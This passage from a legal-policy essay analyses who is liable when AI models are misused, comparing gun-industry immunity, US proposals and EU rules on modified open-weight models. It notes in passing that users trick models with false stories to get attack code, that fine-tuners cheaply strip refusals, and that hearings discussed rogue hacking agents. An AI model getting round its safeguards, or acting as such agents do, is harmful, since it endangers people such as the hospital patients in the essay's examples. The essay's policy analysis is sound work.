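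A narrower Minnesota law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits developers and websites from letting users make realistic images that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts. xAI argues that the law restricts protected expression and holds companies liable for their users' images even when they have safeguards, according to eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. A trial judge refused in September to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Neither court has made a final decision on whether the law is constitutional.

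xAI has meanwhile started suing users who it says evaded Grok's safeguards. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out the awkward timing, since other plaintiffs are arguing that xAI itself is responsible for what Grok makes.

### Claims that do not depend on the answer

Vandana Joshi, one of the plaintiffs in the Florida State University cases, argues that the First Amendment cannot protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her best chance of avoiding the speech question is to focus on what OpenAI did or failed to do about a dangerous user.

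Suppose a locksmith teaching an evening class hears a student say that he plans to rob his neighbour. The locksmith is at fault if he keeps teaching that student, even though there is nothing wrong with the lesson itself. Similarly, a victim can complain that a developer ignored a warning, let a banned user open a second account or never checked who was asking for attack code. A court can judge these failures without deciding which ideas a model may express. The Massachusetts ruling against Meta, which concerned features of Instagram that allegedly harm children, suggests that such claims can also avoid Section 230.

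Recasting a claim will not always defeat a free speech defence. The mushroom hunters also argued that Putnam should have printed a warning, but the Ninth Circuit refused to reintroduce, as a "mere" warning label, a duty it had just rejected. A claim that a model needed a better filter is open to the same objection, because a judge has to decide which answers the filter should have blocked. The patient can answer that objection if the filter would have blocked working attack code, which has little value as speech, but not if it would have blocked general explanations of how attacks work.

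In case A, where nothing alerts the developer to the attacker's purpose, the First Amendment gives the developer a further reason to win if the model supplied only general information. The defence is much less convincing if the model wrote the working code. In case B, where the developer's monitoring flags the attacker's aim, the patient can base her claim on the developer's decision to keep serving the attacker. *Bouck* may even help her if no employee opened the flag. Meta had said that software, not people, reviewed the scam advertisements, and Seeborg replied that a company cannot claim ignorance just by giving the job to a machine. Goldman fairly criticises Seeborg for passing over the hard question of when a machine's detection counts as a company's knowledge, but the patient does not need an answer if she sues in negligence.

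## Firearms immunity and its proposed AI counterpart

Congress could protect AI developers by statute, as it did gun companies in 2005. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (the Arms Act) stops most victims of gun crime from suing the company that made or sold the gun. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to give AI developers a related protection against state law. The Arms Act is a useful guide to what such a protection might do, because courts and legislatures have argued over its exceptions for two decades.

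### The city lawsuits

New Orleans sued the gun industry in October 1998, and Chicago followed two weeks later. More than 30 cities and counties eventually brought similar suits. Chicago, which banned handguns at the time, alleged that manufacturers had oversupplied suburban shops, knowing that many of the guns would end up in the city. It asked for $433 million towards costs such as policing and medical care. Illinois's highest court rejected the suit in 2004, and most of the other cities lost too.

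The suits still put pressure on the industry. In 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to fit locks to its guns and make its dealers follow a code of conduct that no statute required. The Federalist Society's *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a commentary that sides with the industry, argues that the cities never really expected to win and sued to impose restrictions that legislatures would not pass.

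Congress took much the same view. In the Act's findings, reprinted in the United States Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), it accused the people bringing these suits of trying to "circumvent the Legislative branch". It also warned that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" could expand liability in ways no legislature had intended.

### The general bar and its exceptions

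The Act bars civil suits against gun manufacturers, dealers and their trade associations for harm "resulting from the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun or ammunition. It applies to suits by states and cities as well as by injured people. Everytown Law (2026), the legal arm of a gun-control group, explains that courts generally ask whether the Act bars a suit and then whether one of six exceptions lets it proceed.

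Three of the exceptions are barely relevant to AI. They cover breaches of contract or warranty, enforcement of federal gun laws by the U.S. Attorney General, and sellers convicted of supplying a gun they knew a criminal would use for violence or drug trafficking. The other three deal with careless sales, illegal sales and defective guns.

As an exception to the Arms Act's immunity, a victim can sue a seller for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to use it dangerously. In 2012 a Missouri woman, Janet Delana, called a gun shop and begged it not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a pistol, and she killed her father with it the same day. Missouri's highest court held in 2016 that the Act barred Delana's claim for ordinary negligence but not for negligent entrustment,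 and the shop settled for $2.2 million. The exception does not cover manufacturers, which rarely deal with the gunman anyway.

A company also loses its immunity if it knowingly violates a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing of the product" and the violation is closely enough connected to the harm. Lawyers call this the predicate exception because the suit depends on the breach of another law. It covers, for example, a dealer that falsifies its sales records or helps a customer buy a gun for someone who is not allowed to have it. Mexico tried to use this exception in *Smith & Wesson*. The Federalist Society points out that the Supreme Court did not decide there whether a plaintiff needs an earlier ruling that the company broke the law or can prove the violation in the same suit.

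Finally, the Act allows claims over defects in a gun's design or manufacture, but with a large carve-out. If someone fired the gun through "a volitional act that constituted a criminal offense", that act counts as the only legal cause of the injury. The Illinois Supreme Court applied the carve-out strictly in *Adames v. Sheahan* (2009). A 13-year-old boy removed the magazine from his father's pistol, assumed the gun was unloaded, and killed a friend with the bullet left in the chamber. The friend's parents argued that a safer design would have prevented the accident. They lost because the boy had pulled the trigger deliberately and a juvenile court had treated the shooting as an offence.

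### *Soto* and the Sandy Hook settlement

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, using a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. In *Soto v. Bushmaster*, the families of nine victims sued the companies that made and sold the rifle, arguing that selling a military-style rifle to any civilian was negligent entrustment. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2019 because the companies had no reason to think the particular buyer they supplied was dangerous.

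However, the court voted four to three to let the families pursue a claim about advertising. In one advertisement, Bushmaster had told "forces of opposition" to bow down. The families argued that such marketing encouraged civilians to use the rifle for attacks, and so broke Connecticut's general law against unfair trade practices. That law does not mention guns, but the majority held that a statute is "applicable" to gun marketing if it can be applied to it. The Federalist Society objects that this reading makes the exception broad enough to defeat the immunity. It prefers the Ninth Circuit's approach, which excludes statutes that merely restate general tort rules.

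In February 2022 the insurers of Remington, the bankrupt company behind the Bushmaster brand, settled with the families for $73 million. No jury decided whether the advertisements had influenced the gunman, and the families might have struggled to prove it because his mother had chosen the rifle.

New York's legislature found another way to use the exception. In 2008 a federal appeals court had thrown out New York City's suit against gun makers, partly because the city relied on a nuisance law that was not about guns. In 2021 the state passed a nuisance law specifically for the gun industry. It requires gun companies to have reasonable controls against unlawful sale and use, forbids them to endanger the public knowingly or recklessly, and lets injured people sue over violations. The same appeals court rejected the industry's general challenge to it in July 2025, although one of the three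 judges regarded the law as an attempt to evade the Arms Act. Several other states, including New Jersey and California, have similar laws.

Some in Congress want to close this route. The *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft published by U.S. Senator John Curtis, would allow a suit under a state law only if that law set "specific and concrete obligations" for gun companies. Suits based on nuisance or negligence would not qualify. The draft would also require courts to dismiss pending cases that no longer fit an exception, and would let companies that win on immunity recover their legal fees.

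### California's earlier immunity

In 1983, long before the Arms Act, California passed a narrower immunity. Under Section 1714.4 of its Civil Code, a gun was not defective merely because the danger it posed when fired outweighed its benefits. On its face, the section dealt only with product liability and left victims free to sue for negligence.

In July 1993 a man carrying two TEC-9 pistols killed eight people and wounded six in a San Francisco office tower. Survivors and relatives sued the manufacturer, Navegar, for negligence, arguing that it should never have sold such a weapon to the general public. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled for the company. It reasoned that the plaintiffs were in effect arguing that the gun's risks outweighed its benefits, and that section 1714.4 barred such a claim even if it was labeled negligence. The court also found no evidence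 that Navegar's advertising had affected the gunman.

The legislature repealed the section the following year. It added a sentence to the state's general negligence law saying that gun companies are not exempt from the duty of ordinary care. The Arms Act overrode much of that change three years later.

*Merrill* should worry anyone drafting a limited immunity for AI, because a law that bars only claims about a model's design could also defeat many negligence claims. A victim who says that a developer carelessly released a model usually has to say what was wrong with it.

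### One sentence from the White House

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress not allow states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". States would keep control over zoning and their own use of AI, and could still enforce "laws of general applicability" against developers, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

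These recommendations conflict when the injured hospital patient sues for negligence. Negligence law is generally applicable, covering drivers, surgeons and software companies alike. But if she wins, a state court will order the developer to pay because of a crime that someone else committed with its model.

The clause's reach depends largely on the word "penalize". Because penalties normally punish rather than compensate, the clause may cover only fines, prosecutions and perhaps punitive damages, leaving ordinary damages available. Judges could also read it more broadly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked many injury claims. The law firm Alston & Bird calls the clause's reach unclear. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from the Georgetown University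 research centre CSET, describes it as covering developer "liability", and Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits.

The exception for general laws is also uncertain. Kraus notes that "general applicability" can mean laws that do not single out a particular activity. On that reading, states could lose rules written specifically for AI but keep their ordinary laws. He mentions a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Without that law, a negligence suit might survive, but it would be harder to win.

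Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI relies on an accomplice rule that applies to everyone, but a conviction would penalise OpenAI for a gunman's crime. The narrower reading fits the framework better, because a ban on all such claims would leave little of the power to enforce general laws. If Congress chose the broader reading and added no exceptions, AI developers would have more protection than gun companies, since even the shop that ignored Janet Delana's telephone call had to face a lawsuit.

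### What Congress has done since

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address catastrophic risks. Ordinary negligence law does not target AI, so the patient could probably still sue.

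Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care would be good for victims only if they could sue when a company breached it. If only the government could enforce the duty and the bill also displaced state claims, the patient would be worse off than she is now.

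Other proposals would increase developers' liability. Kraus describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would create a duty of care for chatbot developers, phase out Section 230 and preserve state child-safety laws that are stricter than the federal rules.

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that hack computers. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said the makers of a recklessly built model should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The day before, he had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that criminal hacking laws apply to both. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it by 1 October (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models'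 actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

The hearing was mostly about agents acting on their own, though Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties also wanted civil and criminal liability for misuse. Hawley's recklessness standard would be harder for the patient to meet than negligence, because the patient would have to show that the company consciously ignored a serious risk. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, asked the senators to go further and impose strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Strict liability would suit a case in which an agent attacks a hospital unprompted better than one in which a user planned and concealed the attack.

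A week later, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these proposals appears to have become law. President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. The day before Hawley's hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding" but that victims cannot enforce in court.

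Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general investigating OpenAI, wants his state to do almost exactly what the White House would forbid. The criminal penalties he proposed in September would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). A company could have to pay fines, compensate victims, accept a court-appointed monitor or suspend its business in Florida. Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* says the penalties are for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. If participation included giving any answer that helped a criminal, even a careful developer could be penalized, so the bill would need to specify what the company must have known or done wrong.

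### Protection that a developer has to earn

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a middle course. Government-licensed private organisations would set safety and security standards that developers could choose to meet. A certified developer would undergo an annual audit and, in return, would be immune from tort claims for harm caused by a user's misuse.

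A developer would lose the safe harbour by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or by failing to meet the standards. The safe harbour would not cover claims under consumer protection or civil rights laws, or harm done by a model that escaped from the developer's own computers. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. This could be a strong deterrent, but officials may hesitate to use it because they would be punishing careful companies along with careless ones.

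Ball mainly argues that general-purpose AI resembles electricity or the telephone network. A fraud victim cannot sue the telephone company over the fraudster's use of a telephone. Liability is usually limited to foreseeable harms, but Ball doubts that this limit means much for a technology that can help with almost any intellectual task. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be held responsible for everything the drinkers do with their minds from then on.

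The spring comparison is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse, but a much weaker one against negligence liability, under which a careful developer pays nothing. The telephone comparison is weak for hosted models, because a telephone company does not write the fraudster's script and nobody expects it to listen to every call.

Ball also points out that tort law is an expensive way to compensate people. By his figures, victims receive about half of the money that defendants pay, compared with about 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But unlike that programme, his own plan has no fund for the injured. The victim of a certified developer's ordinary carelessness would receive nothing unless she could recover from the attacker or someone else.

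He is open to weaker versions. Lawmakers could withhold the protection above a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. They could also replace it with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The presumption is better for misuse cases because it would still reward certification, but a developer that ignored a clear warning about a particular user could not rely on last year's audit to avoid liability.

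### How far models resemble guns

Gun makers and AI developers can both complain that they sell a product with lawful uses, that some buyers commit crimes with it, and that a few large verdicts could in effect set national policy. If anything, the developers' complaint is stronger, because general-purpose models have far more lawful uses than guns. But the two industries operate in very different legal settings.

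| | Guns | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sell | Dealers need a federal licence | No licence needed |
| Checks on buyers | Licensed dealers must run background checks | Mostly left to the developer |
| Sales law for the exceptions to refer to | Detailed federal and state rules | Very little |
| Control after supply | None | Continuous if the developer hosts the model, none if it publishes the weights |

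Congress gave the immunity to an industry that it already regulated, and it listed that regulation among its reasons in the United States Code. A gun dealer that breaks the sales rules can lose both its licence and its immunity. The White House framework would limit state lawsuits against AI developers, and it also advises Congress against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Without rules on who may have a powerful model, there would be almost no laws whose violation could trigger the predicate exception. California's and New York's laws on safety frameworks would help a little, but they concern catastrophic risks and may not count as laws about sales or marketing.

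The Arms Act's stated purpose is to protect companies whose products "functioned as designed and intended". A gun used to shoot a murder victim has worked as designed, but a model trained to refuse requests for attack code has not worked as designed if a user gets it to write the code by telling it a false story. The argument for immunity is therefore weakest when a safeguard fails, which happens in many cases of misuse.

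The most important difference between gun makers and AI developers is how much control they keep over their products. A gun maker cannot stop a gun from firing once it is sold, so making the company pay for every shooting would mainly discourage it from selling guns. A developer that hosts its model can still intervene when someone misuses it, and the fear of a lawsuit gives it a reason to do so.

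### The four hospital cases under an AI version of the Arms Act

If Congress copied the Arms Act but replaced guns with AI models, the patient in case A, where the attacker hides his purpose, would lose. The developer did not entrust the model to someone it had reason to fear. Even if she could prove that a cheap filter would have stopped the attack, the attacker's crime would count as the only legal cause of her injury, so the developer would have less reason to build the filter. Ball's plan would also leave her without a claim if the developer was certified, but the certifier could have required the filter beforehand.

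Her claim could survive in case B, where the developer's monitoring flags the attacker's aim but the service continues. The flag resembles Janet Delana's telephone call. Even an unread flag might be enough, because the exception for negligent entrustment covers what a seller should have known as well as what it knew. The exception does not apply to manufacturers, so Congress would have to treat a developer that hosts its model as a seller. Ball's safe harbour could be worse for the claimant here, since leaving a flag unread may be ordinary carelessness, which the safe harbour protects. It would probably not protect a developer whose employee read a clear plan to attack a hospital and did nothing.

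The developer in case C advertises to people who want to break into systems, but might escape liability because the Arms Act has no general exception for encouraging crime. The patient could argue that anyone who answers such an advertisement is an obviously dangerous customer. Otherwise, she would need to show that the developer knowingly violated a statute on marketing. Connecticut's highest court might accept a general consumer protection law as such a statute, but the Ninth Circuit might not. An immunity for AI should expressly exclude developers that promote criminal use, so that the patient's claim does not depend on where she sues. Ball's version would probably exclude this developer as reckless.

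In case D, where the attacker uses open weights after someone has removed the safeguards, the original developer would almost certainly be immune. It did not choose the attacker as a customer, and no sales law specified whom it had to exclude. It is less clear whether the person who removed the safeguards would be immune. The Arms Act protects only gun makers with a federal licence, so a criminal who converts pistols gets no immunity. AI developers have no such licence, so unless Congress defined "developer" carefully, someone who removes a model's safeguards could claim the same protection as the company that built the model.

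## Models whose weights are public or modified

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no flagged account to close, so the patient loses her best evidence of carelessness from case B. Someone else may also have changed the model before it causes any harm, so a court has to decide who should be liable for the altered version.

### What a developer gives up

Releasing the weights ends the monitoring and account bans that hosting allows, because requests no longer reach the developer's computers and users don't need an account. The developer also can no longer improve the safeguards quickly or withdraw the model. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and deleting the files from its website doesn't remove the copies people have already made. The developer usually doesn't know who has its model, so it can't notify them of a fault the way a carmaker can notify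 registered owners.

Other people can also remove a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuners can undo a model's trained refusals fairly cheaply while keeping most of its abilities. They may even do so by accident, because training on harmless material can weaken refusals. Fine-tuning through a developer's service carries similar risks, but the developer still holds the weights and can shut down the altered version.

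A developer that publishes a model's weights has to take almost all its precautions before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is usually harder to undo than training the model to refuse. This filtering works better against biological weapons than against hacking, because a model that can write and repair software already has many of the skills an attacker needs. The developer can test the model with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It can also host the model for a few months and see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

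### The developer, the modifier or both

American courts have already decided cases about disabled safety features, mostly on machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand when he reached through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even if it could have foreseen the change, because it had sold a safe machine. Courts in several other states ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the alteration. That approach is riskier for developers who release model weights, because they know that some people will remove the safeguards.

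There is a practical case for holding the original developer liable for modified versions of its model. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that one company can usually reduce a risk at its source more cheaply than a thousand companies can further down the supply chain. But the developer would then also have to pay for harm caused by changes that it did not make and could not have prevented.

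Making only the modifier liable avoids that unfairness. It works well when an established company fine-tunes a model and sells the result, because that company chose the changes and could have tested them. It works badly when the modifier is anonymous or the original model was already dangerous. Williams and colleagues, discussing regulation, also point out that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent company to do.

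The law can also hold both the developer and the modifier responsible. Suppose the patient's loss is $2 million, and a jury finds the modifier 70% responsible and the developer 30%. If each pays only its own share and the modifier has disappeared, she receives $600,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $2 million from the developer, which must then try to recover the modifier's share. States differ on which rule they apply.

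To work out who caused a harmful answer, Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping a copy of the original model and giving it the same requests as the modified one. If only the modified model writes attack code, for example, the modification is probably responsible. This test is easier with open weights because both sides can run the original. But it does not show whether the developer was careless to publish a model whose refusals other people could easily remove.

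### The AI Act's one-third threshold

EU regulators face a similar question when they decide who must comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

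The Commission chose a fraction so that the test would treat large and small models equally. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the fraction depends mainly on the data:

computing power for the modification ÷ computing power for the original ≈ new training data ÷ original training data

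Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion words. A modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion additional words to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tunes it on 50 million words uses about one 300,000th of the original computing power. Most of the original training teaches the model about language and the world. A fine-tuner can change how the model uses that knowledge, including which requests it refuses, with far less training. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

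If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computing power the original model required, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, but must also assess and reduce systemic risks if the original model had them. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently cross the threshold, and expects the number to grow.

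Because the threshold is only indicative, a modification that used little compute but made a model much more dangerous could in principle make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's FAQ, however, presents the one-third figure as the rule. Hacker and Holweg give the example of someone who fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If that person is not a provider, nobody has to assess the risks of the new version.

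According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible for compliance when a modification falls below the threshold. The law firm advises providers to set terms that require modifiers to report their changes and cover any resulting fines. A developer of open weights can hardly enforce such terms against people it doesn't know, and strict terms could also disqualify it from the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models.

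The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a court deciding an injury claim does not have to follow them. A court would be wrong to use the one-third threshold in such a claim, because the amount of computing power used to modify a model is a poor indicator of whether someone carelessly removed a safeguard.

### Judging a modification by its effects

Williams and colleagues propose a test that depends more on what the modifier did. It would cover anyone who intentionally or knowingly made significant changes to a regulated model's safeguards, and anyone who had other reasons to believe their changes could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. These modifiers would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had taken effective measures against it.

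This test would cover the person who removed the safeguards in case D, even if doing so took little computing power. But a criminal is unlikely to register. Williams and colleagues do not recommend regulating modifiers immediately. They note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which were apparently modified versions of other models. Regulating so many modifiers would be hard and could drive out small companies. But if only the original developers were regulated, authorities would be unable to act against a harmful modifier, and many of the possible controls would not work on open models.

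They therefore recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and a legal duty on original developers to consider how others might modify their models. Regulators would monitor the resulting harms to see whether modifiers need rules of their own. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modifier causing concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. They expect victims who sue to have the same difficulty.

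Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that existing liability rules wrongly treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes the model's behavior, risks and suitable uses. Zhang proposes basing liability on control over the model's capabilities. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for their training data, and have to disclose risks and keep records.

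Zhang would judge fine-tuners by an objective standard of foreseeability when their work expands a model's abilities. A company could not escape liability by saying it never considered misuse if a reasonable company would have. Fine-tuners' records would also help victims show who changed what. These rules suit businesses that sell fine-tuned models, but they would do little about anonymous modifiers, who are unlikely to keep records for a court. The rules also should not excuse an original developer that released the model carelessly.

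### Substantial modification and open source in the EU

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new product liability law, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect.

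Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk. But a careful developer will have foreseen the removal in its risk assessment, so the change may not count as substantial. Whoever removed the refusals could then avoid liability as a manufacturer because the developer had been thorough. A court might prevent this by relying on the recitals, in which the European Parliament and Council describe any modification that changes a product's risk profile as substantial.

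The reference to the manufacturer's control causes another difficulty, because a modification is within that control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and open licences generally allow anyone to modify the model. A victim could therefore argue that the original developer remains liable for the altered version. The developer's best reply is that general permission is not consent to every change, especially if the licence forbids dangerous uses. The Commission's guidelines allow open-source licences to include proportionate safety restrictions of this kind.

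Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the Directive to use the same test, so that anyone who becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer. A single test would be simpler for businesses, but if it were only the one-third threshold, almost everyone who removes safeguards would escape both laws. Hacker and Holweg would avoid this by also examining whether the change creates or increases risks.

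The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model purely for research would normally be exempt. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers for its paid services probably would not be, because the Directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. If a business builds an exempt model into its own product, a victim can sue that business, but not the model's developer, over the model's defects.

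It is unclear how many open-weight models qualify for the open-source exemption from product liability. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, but many developers publish a model's weights without the code and data they used to train it. The AI Act separately exempts some open-source providers from certain documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the EU, but these exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. A non-commercial developer of a very powerful model could therefore be exempt from product liability but still have to comply with the AI Act's safety rules.

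### Whether release should create liability

Jeremy Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, argued against holding developers liable for what others do with open models. Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI, was responding to a California bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. He compared a model to a word processor or web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody will use it harmfully. He said that if the makers of such tools were liable, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could create them. He wanted the law to regulate high-risk uses instead.

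Howard also argued that openness improves safety, because more experts can examine a model and find its problems. The hospital in the example could use an open model on its own computers to check its software for flaws without sending sensitive information to another company. A liability rule that ended open release would take that option away.

The main reply is that the developer chooses to release the weights and can foresee and test many of the risks beforehand. A committee of the California State Assembly defended the bill on similar grounds. It thought it reasonable to expect basic risk assessments before release, and noted that developers already claimed to do them. The bill's shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer controlled. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

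The EU has since adopted a narrow rule that includes duties at release. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that companies may not market AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A developer can meet such a duty without monitoring anyone after release, but courts will have to decide whether a safeguard that users can easily remove is reasonable.

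Howard's argument is strong against strict liability for every misuse, because no amount of testing could protect a small developer from an enormous claim. It is weaker against liability for negligence. A company that can afford to train one of the most powerful models can also afford to test it, and a student who fine-tunes a small model to summarise articles would need to do very little to meet the standard of care.

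The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, anyone could soon download a model with abilities that developers now restrict with identity checks. Small companies and independent researchers would also gain those abilities, a large benefit that would be lost if developers stopped publishing weights. Stopping only American developers from publishing weights would do little to hinder attackers, who could still download models from other countries, including China. A US court could order a Chinese developer to pay damages, but the victim might struggle to collect them.

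### The hospital attack with open weights

In case D, a third party has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the attacker runs the altered version where the developer cannot see or stop him. The patient could sue several parties, but those most clearly at fault may be the hardest to find.

| Possible defendant | Can she find them? | Can they pay? | Could they have prevented the harm? |
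|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Perhaps not | Rarely | Yes, by not attacking |
| Person who removed the safeguards | Often only a username | Usually only if it is a company | Yes, by not supplying the altered model |
| Website hosting the altered model | Usually | Perhaps | Partly, by taking the model down |
| Original developer | Usually | Often, if it is a large company | Only by acting before release |

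The person who removed the safeguards is the best defendant for the patient to sue after the attacker. If that person promoted the altered model for hacking, she has a good claim that they encouraged the attack. If they offered it to security researchers, she would have to prove that they were careless to supply it so freely. She has the best chance of compensation if a company sold access to the altered model, because the company would have money and might have kept records of the attacker's requests. A website that only hosted the files could probably rely on Section 230 in the United States, since someone else provided them.

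The original developer did not encourage the attack or know about it, so the patient has to argue that the developer was careless to publish the weights. The developer's tests would be important evidence. Suppose they showed that the model, without its safeguards, could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital, and suppose no comparable model was publicly available. A jury could find that a careful developer would have hosted the model itself or given defenders time to fix their software before publishing the weights. Failing to test the model without its safeguards could also be careless.

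Even then, the patient must prove that the attacker would have failed without this model. If he could have downloaded an equally capable one elsewhere, she will probably lose. The first developer to publish weights with a dangerous new ability therefore faces more legal risk than those that follow, and its risk falls as they catch up. The patient also has less evidence than in the hosted cases, because the developer has no record of the conversations and she may have to rely on the police finding them on the attacker's computer.

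Someone injured through misuse of a modified model would probably lose a product liability claim against the original developer in New York, where *Robinson* protects manufacturers from claims over substantial alterations by others. In a state where courts ask whether the alteration was foreseeable, the injured person could argue that the developer should have filtered its training data or kept the model on its own computers. She would still have to show that one of these alternatives would have prevented her injury without making the model much less useful. This is difficult to show in hacking cases, because removing the dangerous skills could also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

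European law might not help her much more. The developer would argue that the public cannot expect a model to remain safe after someone has deliberately disabled its safeguards for criminal use. The Directive would not cover the person who disabled them if they gave the altered model away outside any commercial activity, although national negligence law might still apply. If a defective product caused her injury but nobody liable can pay, the Directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up a scheme to compensate her, preferably without using public money.

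## How liability changes safeguards and access to useful models

A liability rule affects many people who never sue. A developer that fears lawsuits may add safeguards, but it may also make its model refuse harmless requests, sell only to large companies or release nothing. Without that fear, it may skip cheap precautions. Simple arithmetic shows how the same developer can make different decisions under no liability, negligence and strict liability.

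### One model under three rules

Suppose a model would be worth 100 to society, in any unit of money, and its developer would keep 15 of that. The other 85 would go to users and to people who never touch the model, such as the patients of a hospital that uses it to fix its software. Misuse would cause an expected 30 of harm. A safeguard that costs the developer 4 would cut the expected harm to 12. Assume for now that the safeguard blocks no lawful users.

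| Rule | Developer's return without the safeguard | Developer's return with the safeguard | Developer's choice | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 15 | 15 − 4 = 11 | Release without the safeguard | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Strict liability | 15 − 30 = −15 | 15 − 4 − 12 = −1 | Withhold the model | 0 |
| Negligence | 15 − 18 = −3, or worse | 15 − 4 = 11 | Release with the safeguard | 100 − 4 − 12 = 84 |

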